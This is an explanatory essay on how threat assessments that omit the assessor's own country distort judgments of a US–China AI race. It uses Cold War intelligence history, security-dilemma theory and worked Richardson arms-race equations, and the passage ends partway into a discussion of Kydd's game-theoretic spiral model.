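# One-sided threat assessment and how it distorts the picture of an AI race

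## What is a one-sided threat assessment?

A threat assessment is a judgment of what a rival can do, what it intends and how it would use its forces or technology. Governments have long made such judgments about armies and missiles, and they now make them about artificial intelligence (AI). A one-sided threat assessment leaves out the assessor's own program and how that program affects the rival.

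A threat assessment is one-sided if it describes a rival's posture without asking how the analyst's own country looks to that rival. A state's posture is what it has, what it is building and what it says it will do with it, as an outsider would see it. For example, an American analyst might count the chips in Chinese data centres, read Chinese leaders' speeches and list the Chinese army's AI contracts, but never ask how the American posture looks from Beijing. A Chinese analyst can make the same omission in the other direction. Every fact in both reports may be correct, but part of what each analyst measures may be a response to the posture of the analyst's own country, which the report leaves out.

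### What an assessor judges

Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the US Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) work on the Soviet Union, divides threat assessment into three elements. The most basic is intentions, or whether Soviet leaders meant to attack the United States or Western Europe, and under what conditions. The second is capabilities, the forces they had for carrying out those intentions, and the third is doctrine, their strategy for using those forces. In practice, analysts spent nearly all their effort on capabilities. They more often assumed Soviet intentions than argued for a view of them, and they mostly left doctrine implicit.

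The same division works for AI. Capabilities are chips, electricity, researchers and the performance of the models. Intentions are what a government wants the models for, which might be economic growth, prestige, control at home or military advantage. Doctrine is how its armed forces and security services would use them, for instance whether a commander would let a model pick targets. Chips and test scores are by far the easiest of these to count, so anyone assessing AI programs faces the temptation Garthoff describes.

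A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment on a question. The evidence usually supports a range of values, and analysts have to choose one. A worst-case estimate uses the most dangerous plausible value instead of the most likely one. Garthoff writes that Cold War analysts often leaned toward worst-case estimates because they thought it more prudent to prepare too much than to risk defeat by underestimating the threat.

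That reasoning works if the rival's program does not depend on what one's own side does. Garthoff finds that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet programs might be partly a reaction to American ones. If they were, the estimates could have increased the Soviet threat by leading to new American policies and weapons. Garthoff calls this oversight a "blind spot" and attributes it partly to the estimators' habit of seeing Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

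An assessor can make a one-sided threat assessment in good faith, unlike threat inflation, which means overstating a danger because doing so serves an interest. One-sided assessment also differs from mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks and sets priorities as the assessor does, although the two often occur together. For example, an official who knows that their own country's build-up is defensive may assume that the rival knows this too, and then can explain the rival's alarm only as malice.

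A one-sided threat assessment is usually contrasted with a net assessment, which compares both sides' strengths, weaknesses and likely interaction. The Pentagon has had an office for this work since 1973. According to Spevacek's *Net Assessment*, a research guide for the US Agency for International Development, a 2009 Pentagon directive defined the task as comparing the military, technological, political, economic and other factors that govern the relative military capability of nations. Practitioners disagree about what counts as a net assessment, but the principles Spevacek lists include attention to "action-reaction" dynamics and to how efficiently each power, including the United States, is running its side of the competition.

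An assessment can include data on both countries and still not meet that standard. For example, a chart of how many months Chinese models trail American ones doesn't show whether either country is speeding up because of the other. Net assessment also rests on assumptions about the rival. In one account that Spevacek summarises, net assessors assume from the start that dealings between states are inherently competitive.

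### The security dilemma

The case for looking at one's own side rests on the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, even if neither wants conquest. Two scholars described this problem at about the same time. One of them, John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, started from groups that live alongside one another with no authority above them. Each must worry that the others will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. This makes the others less safe, and they prepare for the worst by doing the same. Since nobody ever feels entirely secure, the competition has no natural stopping point, and Herz called it a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation".

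People can often protect themselves without threatening others, but states mostly cannot. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that a householder's window bars threaten only burglars, whereas a navy strong enough to protect one country's shipping can also raid another country's coast. Its main example comes from before the First World War, when Germany began building a powerful fleet and Britain objected that the fleet could only be an offensive weapon. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin.

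Jervis judges that the British were right to see the German navy as an instrument against them. But they often overlooked what the Germans knew well, that German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet in any quarrel, whatever Britain intended. Grey compared the two fleets but left out how the British one looked from Germany. That omission is harder to correct than leaving out the British fleet altogether.

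In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture given at the University of Notre Dame and published in 1950, Herbert Butterfield wrote that in the middle of a fight "we see only the sins of the enemy" and miss the predicament that both sides share. Long afterwards, a historian may find that both sides were half right, one perhaps too wilful and the other perhaps too proud. *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (Booth and Wheeler, 2008) compares Butterfield, who returned to the subject in a 1951 book, with Herz, its other pioneer. In its account, Herz thought that fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield thought the fear arose because people could not understand how their own peaceful motives and defensive steps could seem threatening to others.

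Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders would ever overcome this. Herz disagreed, according to *'To put oneself into the other fellow's place'*, a study of his thought. Their disagreement matters in practice because a better way of assessing rivals is worth designing only if officials can take a rival's fear seriously, and they often don't. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) gives the example of a NATO video that answered Russian "myths" by describing the alliance as purely defensive. According to the article, that description might be accurate, and Russia might still have valid reasons to regard NATO's eastward expansion as a threat.

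Booth and Wheeler split the security dilemma into two decisions. Officials must first decide whether a rival is arming to protect itself or to change the existing order in its favour, which is the dilemma of interpretation. They must then decide whether to deter the rival or reassure it, which is the dilemma of response. They cannot be certain of the rival's motives, partly because they cannot fully know what their foreign counterparts are thinking and partly because even defensive weapons can help in an attack. The George W. Bush administration, for example, justified missile defence as protection against a limited strike by a country such as Iran or North Korea, but critics replied that the same system, combined with American nuclear missiles, could help disarm an enemy.

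Officials use a threat assessment to try to settle the dilemma of interpretation. If they conclude that the rival is hostile, they see what Booth and Wheeler call a "strategic challenge" rather than a dilemma. If they are wrong and respond with a build-up, both sides can end up less secure even though neither wanted a contest.

MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares scholars' two standard models of such contests. In the spiral model, hostility grows because each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. Threats meant to make the rival back down frighten or anger it into doing more, until two states with only minor differences may go to war. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive, and restraint encourages it to press on. It sees concessions as weakness, raises its demands and may dismiss a later warning that is serious.

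The models recommend opposite policies, and each policy can do harm where the other would have worked. But Jervis (1988) argues in *War and Misperception* that their supporters disagree less about theory than about what a particular state intends. Rivals can also differ in how much their effort depends on anyone else. A reacting rival's effort depends largely on what the other side does, while a determined rival would make much the same effort regardless. A determined rival need not be an aggressor. For example, a government that wants AI mainly for economic growth might build just as hard if it had no enemies.

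Analysts who leave their own side's program out of an assessment are in effect assuming, without checking, that the rival is determined. Sometimes they are right. Jervis thinks the rising tension between the United States and Japan throughout the 1930s mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, although the threats and countermeasures on both sides looked like a spiral. In his view, Japan preferred risking defeat to giving up its dominance of China, and the United States preferred fighting to accepting that dominance. A cycle of moves and countermoves is therefore weak evidence that either side has misread the other.

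### What "race" means for AI

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. The US government uses this framing in its AI Action Plan, which refers to "winning the AI race". Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the phrase as a sign that the United States and China are already in Herz's security dilemma.

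The word "race" can refer to at least three contests. In one, countries or companies compete to build the strongest models. In another, they compete to spread AI through their economies, and a country with slightly weaker models could lead if its factories, hospitals and ministries used them more effectively. In a third, armed forces compete to put AI into weapons, intelligence work and command. Evidence about one contest is often poor evidence about the others. For example, a model's high score on a mathematics test shows little about what an army has in the field, and an army can do a good deal with models that are far from the best.

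Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found broad agreement that the label "arms race" does not fit AI competition in general. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across the economy and society, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. For example, a model that helps a Chinese hospital read scans does not make Americans less safe. An assessor who counts every data centre as armament will therefore overstate the danger.

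Some writers Hatz reviews prefer the term "technology race". One group's model combines the security dilemma of the nuclear competition with features of a patent race, in which nobody knows how far off the prize is and the first to reach it gains an advantage. Another draws on the US–Soviet space race, where prestige drove much of the effort.

The objection has limits. Hatz notes that scholars who reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole still accept that a technology race could contain an arms race in military applications. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use the term for military competition and hold that arms-race dynamics are already observable there. The breadth of the technology also makes it even harder than usual for a foreign observer to tell a defensive or civilian program from an offensive one, because a bank and a navy can run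 the same model on the same chips. Dropping the phrase "arms race" makes it clearer what counts as a weapon, but it does not resolve the dilemma of interpretation.

Race framing can also lead people to overlook options. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, which Jervis reproduces in part. Nicholson compared what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did and if both did, and he concluded that Britain should build. He considered both sides' moves with some care, but he took it for granted that there would be a race and never mentioned the case in which neither country built. Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

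### Who assesses rival AI programs

Intelligence agencies write some of these assessments, both as secret estimates and as public documents such as the annual threat assessment of the US Director of National Intelligence. Their job is to study foreign countries, so their reports on Chinese AI do not normally include a chapter on American laboratories. Legislative committees, such as the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, hold hearings and publish findings, usually to advance a law or restriction.

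The laboratories, meaning the companies that build the most capable models, also describe their foreign competitors to officials and the public. They know their own programs better than any agency does, but they have money at stake in how governments see the competition, so there is always a risk that they will inflate the threat. Think tanks and university centres work mainly from public sources and are freer to examine both countries, though many of them write for one government's officials. China also has such centres, including Xiao's at Tsinghua, but the Chinese state keeps most of its own assessments secret.

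Any of these bodies can describe a rival's program carefully and accurately while leaving out its own country. How much of that description of the rival's strength, motives and likely next move would have to change if the writers included their own country?

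## How does leaving out one's own side distort the estimate?

An assessor who leaves out their own country can misjudge the rival's relative strength, its reasons for building and its likely next move. They often overestimate a threat, but they can also miss one.

### Growth without a comparison

The gap between two programs changes by the difference in how much each one grows, so the rival's growth alone can't show whether the gap is widening or closing.

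An estimate that counts only Chinese spending on AI shows how fast it is growing but not how far it trails American spending. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail US Peers* (2026), the credit-rating agency Moody's expects capital spending by China's leading technology companies to rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to between $140 billion and $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027. Compared with a year earlier, Tencent spent 176% more in the quarter that ended in June 2026, and Baidu spent nearly three times as much. Moody's expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026.

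Computing capacity follows the same pattern. The International Energy Agency expects China's data centres to grow from 28 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 67 by 2030, and American ones from 52 to 100. The American lead would widen from 24 gigawatts to 33. An analyst who looked only at China would see capacity more than double and might well report that China was catching up.

An analyst who counts both countries still has to choose between comparing the absolute gap and comparing growth rates. On the same forecast, Chinese capacity grows by about 19% a year and American capacity by about 14%, so China's rises from 54% of the American total to 67%, even though the absolute gap widens. At those rates, China would catch up in about 2039. The gap matters more for how much computing each country can use in the next few years, while the growth rates matter more for a forecast of the 2030s.

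The choice of measure makes an even bigger difference. BOFIT's *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), a review from a Bank of Finland research institute, cites an estimate that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as Chinese ones. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, according to Stanford University figures in Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*, yet the same Stanford index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7% in March 2026. Comparing only money would make China look much further behind than its models are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

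From China, the same period can look like a failure to keep up. Caixin Global's July 2026 commentary *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* describes American AI spending as having "exploded" while China's investment engine "is sputtering". Leaving out one's own side also distorted Cold War judgments about growth. Garthoff notes that some Americans called a Soviet nuclear build-up "unprecedented" although it followed an American one of almost the same size.

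### Reaction mistaken for drive

A simple equation, with invented numbers, shows what happens when an analyst ignores a rival's reactions. Let R be the rival's effort and O the effort of the analyst's own country, in the same units, and suppose that

R = 10 + 0.8·O

A rival might make 10 units of effort regardless of what the analyst's side does, plus 0.8 of a unit for each unit that side makes. If the analyst's side makes 50 units, the rival makes 10 + 40, or 50. An analyst who studies only the rival attributes all 50 units to its ambition, when ambition accounts for only 10 and the other 40 are a response to the analyst's own side.

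The mistake has no visible effect until the analyst's own country changes course:

| Own effort (O) | Rival's actual effort (R) | Forecast by an analyst who omits O |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 75 | 70 | 50 |

If the government asks what would happen if it halved its effort to 25 units, the analyst answers that the rival would carry on at 50. Restraint then looks futile because it seems to leave the country 25 units behind. In fact, the rival would fall back to 30, leaving the country only 5 units behind. The government might still reasonably refuse to cut, but it would be basing that decision on the smaller gap.

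If the government instead raises its effort to 75, the analyst underestimates the rival's effort. The analyst forecasts a lead of 25 units, but the rival responds and the lead is only 5. American estimators made this kind of error between 1963 and 1968, when they forecast far too few Soviet missiles. They assumed the Soviet Union would settle for a force no bigger than the American one, and perhaps smaller. Garthoff finds this assumption hard to understand, because the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had already chosen to build more than 1,000 long-range missiles.

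Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a cause that is correlated with a variable it includes, the estimated effect of that variable also reflects the missing cause. Suppose O rises by 5 units a year. R then rises by 4 units a year (0.8 × 5), although the rival's own ambition stays at 10. An analyst who fits a trend line to the rival's figures will find steady growth and may describe it as a long-term drive for supremacy.

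Leaving out one's own side is the error behind the "blind spot" that Garthoff found in the Cold War estimates. Analysts treated Soviet intentions and capabilities as "given", though some would have admitted that their reading of the intentions was subjective. More data on Soviet forces could make a missile count more accurate, but analysts could not tell how many of those missiles were a response to American ones without also looking at the American program.

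Worst-case estimates can also lead to unnecessary effort, and in the equation above, every 10 units of it lead the rival to add another 8. Treating the threat as given left out this response, so worst-case estimates looked as harmless as buying too much fire insurance, which doesn't make a fire more likely.

None of this shows that a real rival is reacting. A determined rival might have R = 50 whatever O is, in which case an analyst who ignored O would be right. Another rival might ease off when it meets resistance, as the deterrence model suggests. If R = 60 − 0.2·O, then halving O from 50 to 25 would raise R to 55, and an analyst who ignored O would underestimate the danger of restraint. All three rivals make an effort of 50 when O is 50, so an analyst can't tell them apart from a single observation.

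Adding data on one's own country isn't enough to show how much each side is responding to the other. The standard way to study arms races is the Richardson model, which Nikolaidou and Smith, in *Arms race models and econometric applications*, describe as a pair of equations in which each country's weapons depend on the other's. If both countries respond to each other, a parallel rise in their efforts doesn't show how strongly either responds. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, survey this identification problem along with others, such as the role of expectations. A government may build in response to what it thinks the rival will have in five years, and data on past spending don't show that expectation.

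Two programs may also grow side by side for a common reason, such as better chips. Kempkey and colleagues distinguish "genuinely reciprocal" competition from "parallel modernization". Scholars have confused the two before. *Simple Tests for Arms Races and War* (Miller, 2025) recounts the criticism of a well-known measure of arms races from 1979, which would also have picked up build-ups by one country alone. An analyst who assumes that a rival's every move is a response still relies on an unchecked assumption.

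There is some evidence that AI development in China reacts to American policy. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied the code of language-model projects to build on it ("forking"). Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for China-linked projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also gave relatively more attention to methods that need less computing power. An American who forecast Chinese progress from the supply of chips alone would have missed this adjustment and probably underestimated that progress.

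But these are associations, and both governments had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls tightened. The figures also show a change in the kind of work Chinese developers did, which is different from a change in China's total effort.

China's national AI plan of July 2017, which set the goal of leading the world by 2030, shows how hard it is to tell whether a country is reacting to a rival or pursuing its own ambitions. American technology and defence circles noticed the plan immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the Obama administration had published its own reports on AI in late 2016. In *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a 2018 New York Times article, the analyst Elsa Kania, who helped translate the Chinese plan, described those reports as "seemingly the impetus" for it. A reader who knew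 only the Chinese plan would have seen it as an unprompted bid for leadership.

Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found a similar influence on military thinking. Chinese military researchers had closely followed the Pentagon's "Third Offset", a strategy to regain a military edge through AI and related technologies, and feared a "generational gap" between the two forces. But Kania also lists a Chinese three-year plan for AI from May 2016, some months before the American reports, and describes Chinese leaders' hopes for economic growth and tighter social control. The American program seems to have added to China's own reasons for investing in AI, though the documents don't show how much each contributed.

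They also do not show what China would do if the United States slowed down. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has advised American military leaders to avoid arms racing but considers it unclear whether China would hold back in return. It notes that Chinese experts often cite their country's gap with the United States as a reason to speed up. That would fit the idea that China is reacting to the United States, although experts everywhere have an interest in pointing to a foreign lead when they ask for money.

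### Misjudged intentions

The same omission affects judgments about what kind of rival one is facing. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a rival is determined or reacting, and then sees it build up its forces. The probability of that build-up, again with invented numbers, is:

- 0.9 if the rival is determined
- 0.8 if it is reacting and the analyst's own country has built up
- 0.3 if it is reacting and the analyst's own country has not

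Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, weights each explanation by how strongly it predicted what happened. Suppose the analyst's country has in fact built up. An analyst who overlooks this uses 0.3 for the reacting rival and gets

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

An analyst who counts it uses 0.8 and gets

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

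The first analyst is now fairly confident (0.75) that the rival is determined. The second has learned almost nothing, because either kind of rival would probably have built up in those circumstances. If the analyst's country really had held back, 0.75 would be the right estimate, and the rival's build-up would be good reason for concern.

Repetition makes the error worse. If this happens three times, and each build-up counts as separate evidence, an analyst who ignores their own side becomes 96% sure that the rival is determined. The correct figures give a probability of only 59%. An analyst can therefore watch a rival for a long time and become very confident about its motives without learning much about them.

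This bias can also make an analyst too trusting. Suppose the analyst's country builds up and the rival does not. An analyst who overlooks the home build-up puts the chance of a determined rival at about 13%, when the correct figure is 33%. The analyst thinks a reacting rival would have had little to react to, and so takes the rival's inaction as stronger evidence of a reacting rival than it is.

The CIA's 1976 Team B report shows how an inquiry into motives can leave out half of the evidence. Outside critics of the official estimates of Soviet strategic forces wrote it. They made no attempt at "anything like a net assessment" and mentioned American capabilities only to give perspective to certain Soviet programs, since their subject was what the Russians were "striving for". They concluded that the Soviet build-up exceeded any requirement for mutual deterrence. Garthoff replies that the United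 States also professed to seek mutual deterrence and had built even larger forces. If forces larger than deterrence requires are evidence of aggressive intent, then American forces were evidence of it too.

*From the Archive* (2025) reprints Team B's argument that official estimates up to 1975 had misunderstood why the Soviet Union was arming and had therefore understated the threat. Better attention to motives won't always make a rival look milder, because a rival that arms out of fear may still attack in a crisis. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that a sense of inferiority had helped drive the Soviet effort to match or surpass the United States, and that Soviet military models assumed a first strike by NATO. Former officials have reason to describe their plans as defensive,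 but the interviews also indicated that Soviet leaders had not ruled out striking first, a danger that American officials had come to play down.

Analysts are most likely to misjudge a country's intentions when they infer them mostly from its military forces. According to *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*, most National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union in the late 1970s still reflected little effort to understand its political aims.

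That inference is even harder with AI, because military and civilian programs look alike from outside. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) calls the ease of telling them apart "dual-use distinguishability". When it is low, a build-up is about equally likely under either motive, so seeing one should hardly change an analyst's view of which motive is behind it.

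### Uneven evidence

Analysts usually know their own country's failures in some detail. They may have read about a delayed data centre, worked on a cancelled project or watched a model fail in an exercise. For the rival country, they have announcements, budgets and demonstrations, and they must decide what to assume about the rest.

Suppose that two countries each run ten military AI projects and that five succeed in each. An analyst knows which of their own country's projects failed and counts five. They can't tell which of the rival's failed, so to be safe they count all ten. The rival then appears to have a two-to-one lead, although the programs are equal. If each project had an even chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would succeed was about one in a thousand, so the total is implausible even though each project could plausibly have succeeded. According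 to Garthoff, CIA analysts found a version of this problem in 1982, when reasonable projections for individual Soviet weapons added up to more than the Soviet Union was likely to buy.

Using different rules for the two countries distorts the comparison. If the analyst counted announced projects for both, or estimated the failure rate for both, the two programs would look equal again. Counting only the rival's proven successes would not be a safe correction, since a secretive government may have strengths nobody abroad has seen.

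Analysts miss some evidence because they don't look for it. Bresnick points out in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that assessments of Chinese military AI often leave out what Chinese experts think about their country's progress, or lack of it. Those experts may be wrong, or may exaggerate problems to win funding, but an analyst who reads about failures only in English will find mostly American ones.

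Writers fill other gaps with guesses. In Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), the writer admitted that comprehensive figures were lacking but still reported an "indication" that China intended to spend "much, much more" on AI research than the United States. The 2025 figures show more private investment in the United States than in China, although they do not measure government research.

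A rival can also exploit gaps in a one-sided assessment. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, cites AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are relatively easy to fake. Other countries might respond to a faked advance by spending heavily to copy a capability that may be unachievable.

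## How can a wrong estimate speed up an arms race?

A wrong estimate becomes more dangerous once governments act on it. A government builds forces to match what it thinks its rival has, the rival sees those forces and responds, and the government includes that response in its next estimate. If both sides make the same mistake, each side's buildup makes the other's estimate look more accurate.

### The spiral, step by step

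Jervis (1976), in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, sums up the security dilemma in a sentence that NonZero Newsletter quotes: states which seek the ability to defend themselves get "too much and too little". They get too much because they can now also attack, and too little because others arm in response. His 1978 article describes how this can grow into a spiral:

1. A government that wants only to keep what it has builds up its forces, which could also serve for an attack.
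2. Its rival can't be sure of that government's aims, fears an attack and arms too.
3. The first government thinks its own peaceful aims are obvious. It sees no innocent reason for the rival's response and concludes that the rival is aggressive.
4. It builds more because of that conclusion, and the rival reasons in the same way.

One-sided threat assessment causes harm at the third step. Jervis describes two linked failures of empathy. Leaders don't see that their own arms may alarm others, so they can't see that others may be arming out of fear. His example is a 1949 exchange in the US Senate about the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally suggested that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, agreed and said that any nation that felt targeted should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." By that reasoning,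 a Soviet protest could only be a sign of guilt.

According to Jervis, leaders who reason like this think the only drawback of a build-up is the money it costs. They also give little thought to conciliation, because they believe only military strength can make them safer.

Such views can change. By the mid-1970s, most American decision makers accepted that the Soviet Union might fear an American attack, and 36% of military officers considered Soviet motives mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had disagreed over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or only to expand. Jervis thinks this shift partly explains why tension between the two countries eased in the 1970s.

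But a government that worries too much about spirals can make the opposite mistake. Jervis writes that the British were inclined to think Hitler had only limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about what caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to the Germany they faced.

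Not every spiral starts with a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, a note for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out what a spiral consists of. In the spirals Van Evera calls tragedies, a government knows that its forces threaten the rival and expects a hostile response, but has no other way to be safe. Other spirals are blunders. A government may threaten a rival in the false belief that the rival will give in, and then decide the threat was too mild. Or it may harm a rival's interests without noticing, and treat the reaction as unprovoked. In 1950, for example, American forces in Korea advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, because the United States failed to see that China had a vital interest in keeping them away.

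One-sided assessment encourages blunders like the advance to the Yalu in 1950. Van Evera proposes that states study how others see their interests and stop sugar-coating their own past conduct. That could have helped in 1950, but it would do much less to stop a tragic spiral, in which the government already knows it is frightening its rival.

### When technology makes it worse

The same wrong estimate can do much more harm in one period than in another. Jervis attributes much of the difference to whether attack or defence has the advantage. One test is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack.

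Suppose a rival spends an extra $100 million on its military forces. If it takes $50 million to offset them, the rival needs only $25 million to offset that, and each later response is also half as large as the one before, the two countries' extra spending levels off at a total of $200 million. If it takes $150 million to offset the first $100 million, and each later response is also 50% larger than the last, spending has no natural limit. A false alarm about the rival's forces would therefore cause a limited rise in spending in the first case and an ever-growing one in the second.

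When attacking is easier than defending, estimates also get worse. Leaders who expect wars to be short and decisive can't risk waiting for clear evidence that a rival is building new weapons, and they become quicker to read unclear evidence as a sign of aggression. Jervis therefore expects two states that both accept the existing order to arm against each other by mistake more often.

Before 1914, many European leaders believed that attackers had the advantage, because Bismarck had won quick and fairly easy victories in the nineteenth century. Governments spent heavily on defence and raised their spending sharply when the other side did. Then trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. The governments had misjudged the technology as well as each other, and Jervis thinks they would have rushed to their own trenches if they had known.

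The danger also depends on whether outsiders can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. Jervis calls a world "doubly dangerous" when outsiders can't tell them apart and attack has the advantage. If defence has the advantage instead, states may still be able to make themselves safe without greatly threatening each other. If the weapons are easy to tell apart, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, and others get some warning when a state prepares to attack.

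The harm done by overestimating a rival's weapons depends partly on what the weapons can do. Land-based nuclear missiles can destroy each other, so neither superpower could ignore how many the other had. Submarine-based missiles can't be used against other submarines, and in 1978 Jervis thought they were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. If both sides relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond, so overestimating the rival's missiles would do much less harm.

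Jervis also gives the objections to this argument. Other countries might see a smaller missile force as a sign of weak will, and a side that believed superiority mattered might stand firmer in a crisis. Governments may therefore respond to a rival's total even when it doesn't threaten their own forces. This could easily happen with AI, where a high-ranking model brings prestige whether or not it brings a military advantage.

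AI programs for civilian and military use look much alike from outside, so AI lacks one of the two conditions that promote stability. It is less clear whether AI favours attack over defence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports fears that advanced AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Either could leave the rival unable to strike back after a nuclear attack.

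James Fearon disputes this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that a defender could use decoys, move forces unpredictably and keep systems off networks, while the attacker could never test the whole plan in realistic conditions. In the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. Even if Fearon is right, a government that thinks its rival is about to gain such a power might attack to prevent it.

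### Richardson's equations

The Richardson model, named after the British physicist and Quaker Lewis Richardson, makes it possible to calculate the effect of a wrong estimate. *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model* gives the classical version:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast they are changing. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country responds to the other out of fear, while a and b measure how much the burden of arming holds each country back. The terms g and h cover everything that doesn't depend on the rival's arms, such as old grievances or ambition.

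Suppose the countries are identical, with a = b = 1, k = l = 0.6 and g = h = 10. Setting the rates of change to zero gives x = 0.6·y + 10 and y = 0.6·x + 10, so both countries settle at 25.

Now suppose that each country overestimates the other by a fraction m. The first country responds to (1 + m)·y instead of y, and the second responds to (1 + m)·x instead of x. If m is 50%, the response of 0.6 becomes 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9. The resting point is now where x = 0.9·x + 10, so both countries settle at 100, four times the level they would reach with accurate estimates.

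The effect is so large because each side's mistake increases the other's. At the start, each country has 25 units but believes its rival has 37.5, so it wants 0.6 × 37.5 + 10, or 32.5 units. If both build up to that level, each then thinks the other has nearly 49 and wants still more. The first round adds only 7.5 units to each country's forces. The other 67.5 come from later rounds, in which each country again overestimates, and responds to, a build-up that its own forces helped to cause.

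The damage also grows faster than the error. If both countries overestimate by 10%, their arms levels settle at about 29. A 25% error takes them to 40, and a 60% error takes them to 250. At two thirds, the response reaches 1 and exactly cancels the burden of arming, so the levels never settle.

The result also depends on what the rival is like. The table shows where two countries, A and B, would settle, including two cases in which B does not follow the equation above:

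| Case | A settles at | B settles at |
|---|---|---|
| Both estimate correctly | 25 | 25 |
| Only A overestimates, by 50% | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| Both overestimate by 50% | 100 | 100 |
| Both overestimate by two thirds | No limit | No limit |
| Only A overestimates, by 50%; B stays at 25 whatever A does | 32.5 | 25 |
| Only A overestimates, by 50%; B eases off as A builds (y = 40 − 0.6·x) | 29.9 | 22.1 |

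When only A is wrong, A ends up with 65% more arms than it needed and faces a rival that is 39% stronger than before. A's leaders might well still regard the policy as a success, because A is ahead of B. Against a determined rival, the same mistake wastes 7.5 units but causes no further buildup. Against a rival that backs down when it meets resistance, as in the deterrence model, the mistake leaves the rival weaker. An overestimate leads to a spiral only if the rival reacts by building more.

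A spiral can also make a bad estimate look accurate. Suppose time in the equations is measured in years, and both countries start with 25 units and overestimate each other by 50%. In less than two years, each has more than the 37.5 units its rival wrongly believed it had at the start. Analysts who looked back at the old estimate might conclude that it was right but slightly early. They would have no reason to look for the error unless they asked what their own country had done in the meantime.

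These numbers show how an error could grow, but they can't forecast a real race. In Richardson's model, states respond automatically and never choose to negotiate, hide their forces or attack. The constants never change, although a real government would probably resist further spending more strongly as the cost rose. Where the equations have no resting point, something outside them, such as a budget crisis, an agreement or a war, would have to end the race. The model also doesn't explain when a race leads to war.

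The form of the error matters too. The example assumes that analysts always exaggerate by the same percentage, so their error grows with the rival's forces. If each country instead added a fixed 12.5 units to its estimate of the other, both would settle at about 44, and a fixed error of any size would still leave a resting point. In the model, correcting either kind of error would bring both countries back to 25. Real governments would find it harder to cut back because they would already have built the weapons and the factories.

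Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well. But governments reacted unusually strongly to each other in those years, so the equations may not work as well for a calmer rivalry.

### Can careful analysts start a spiral?

The countries in Richardson's model don't need to be biased to arm against each other, but they also don't reason about each other's motives. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) modeled an arms race between countries that do. Kydd found that one side's build-up could give the other good reason to be more afraid, even without the psychological bias that others had often used to explain growing suspicion.

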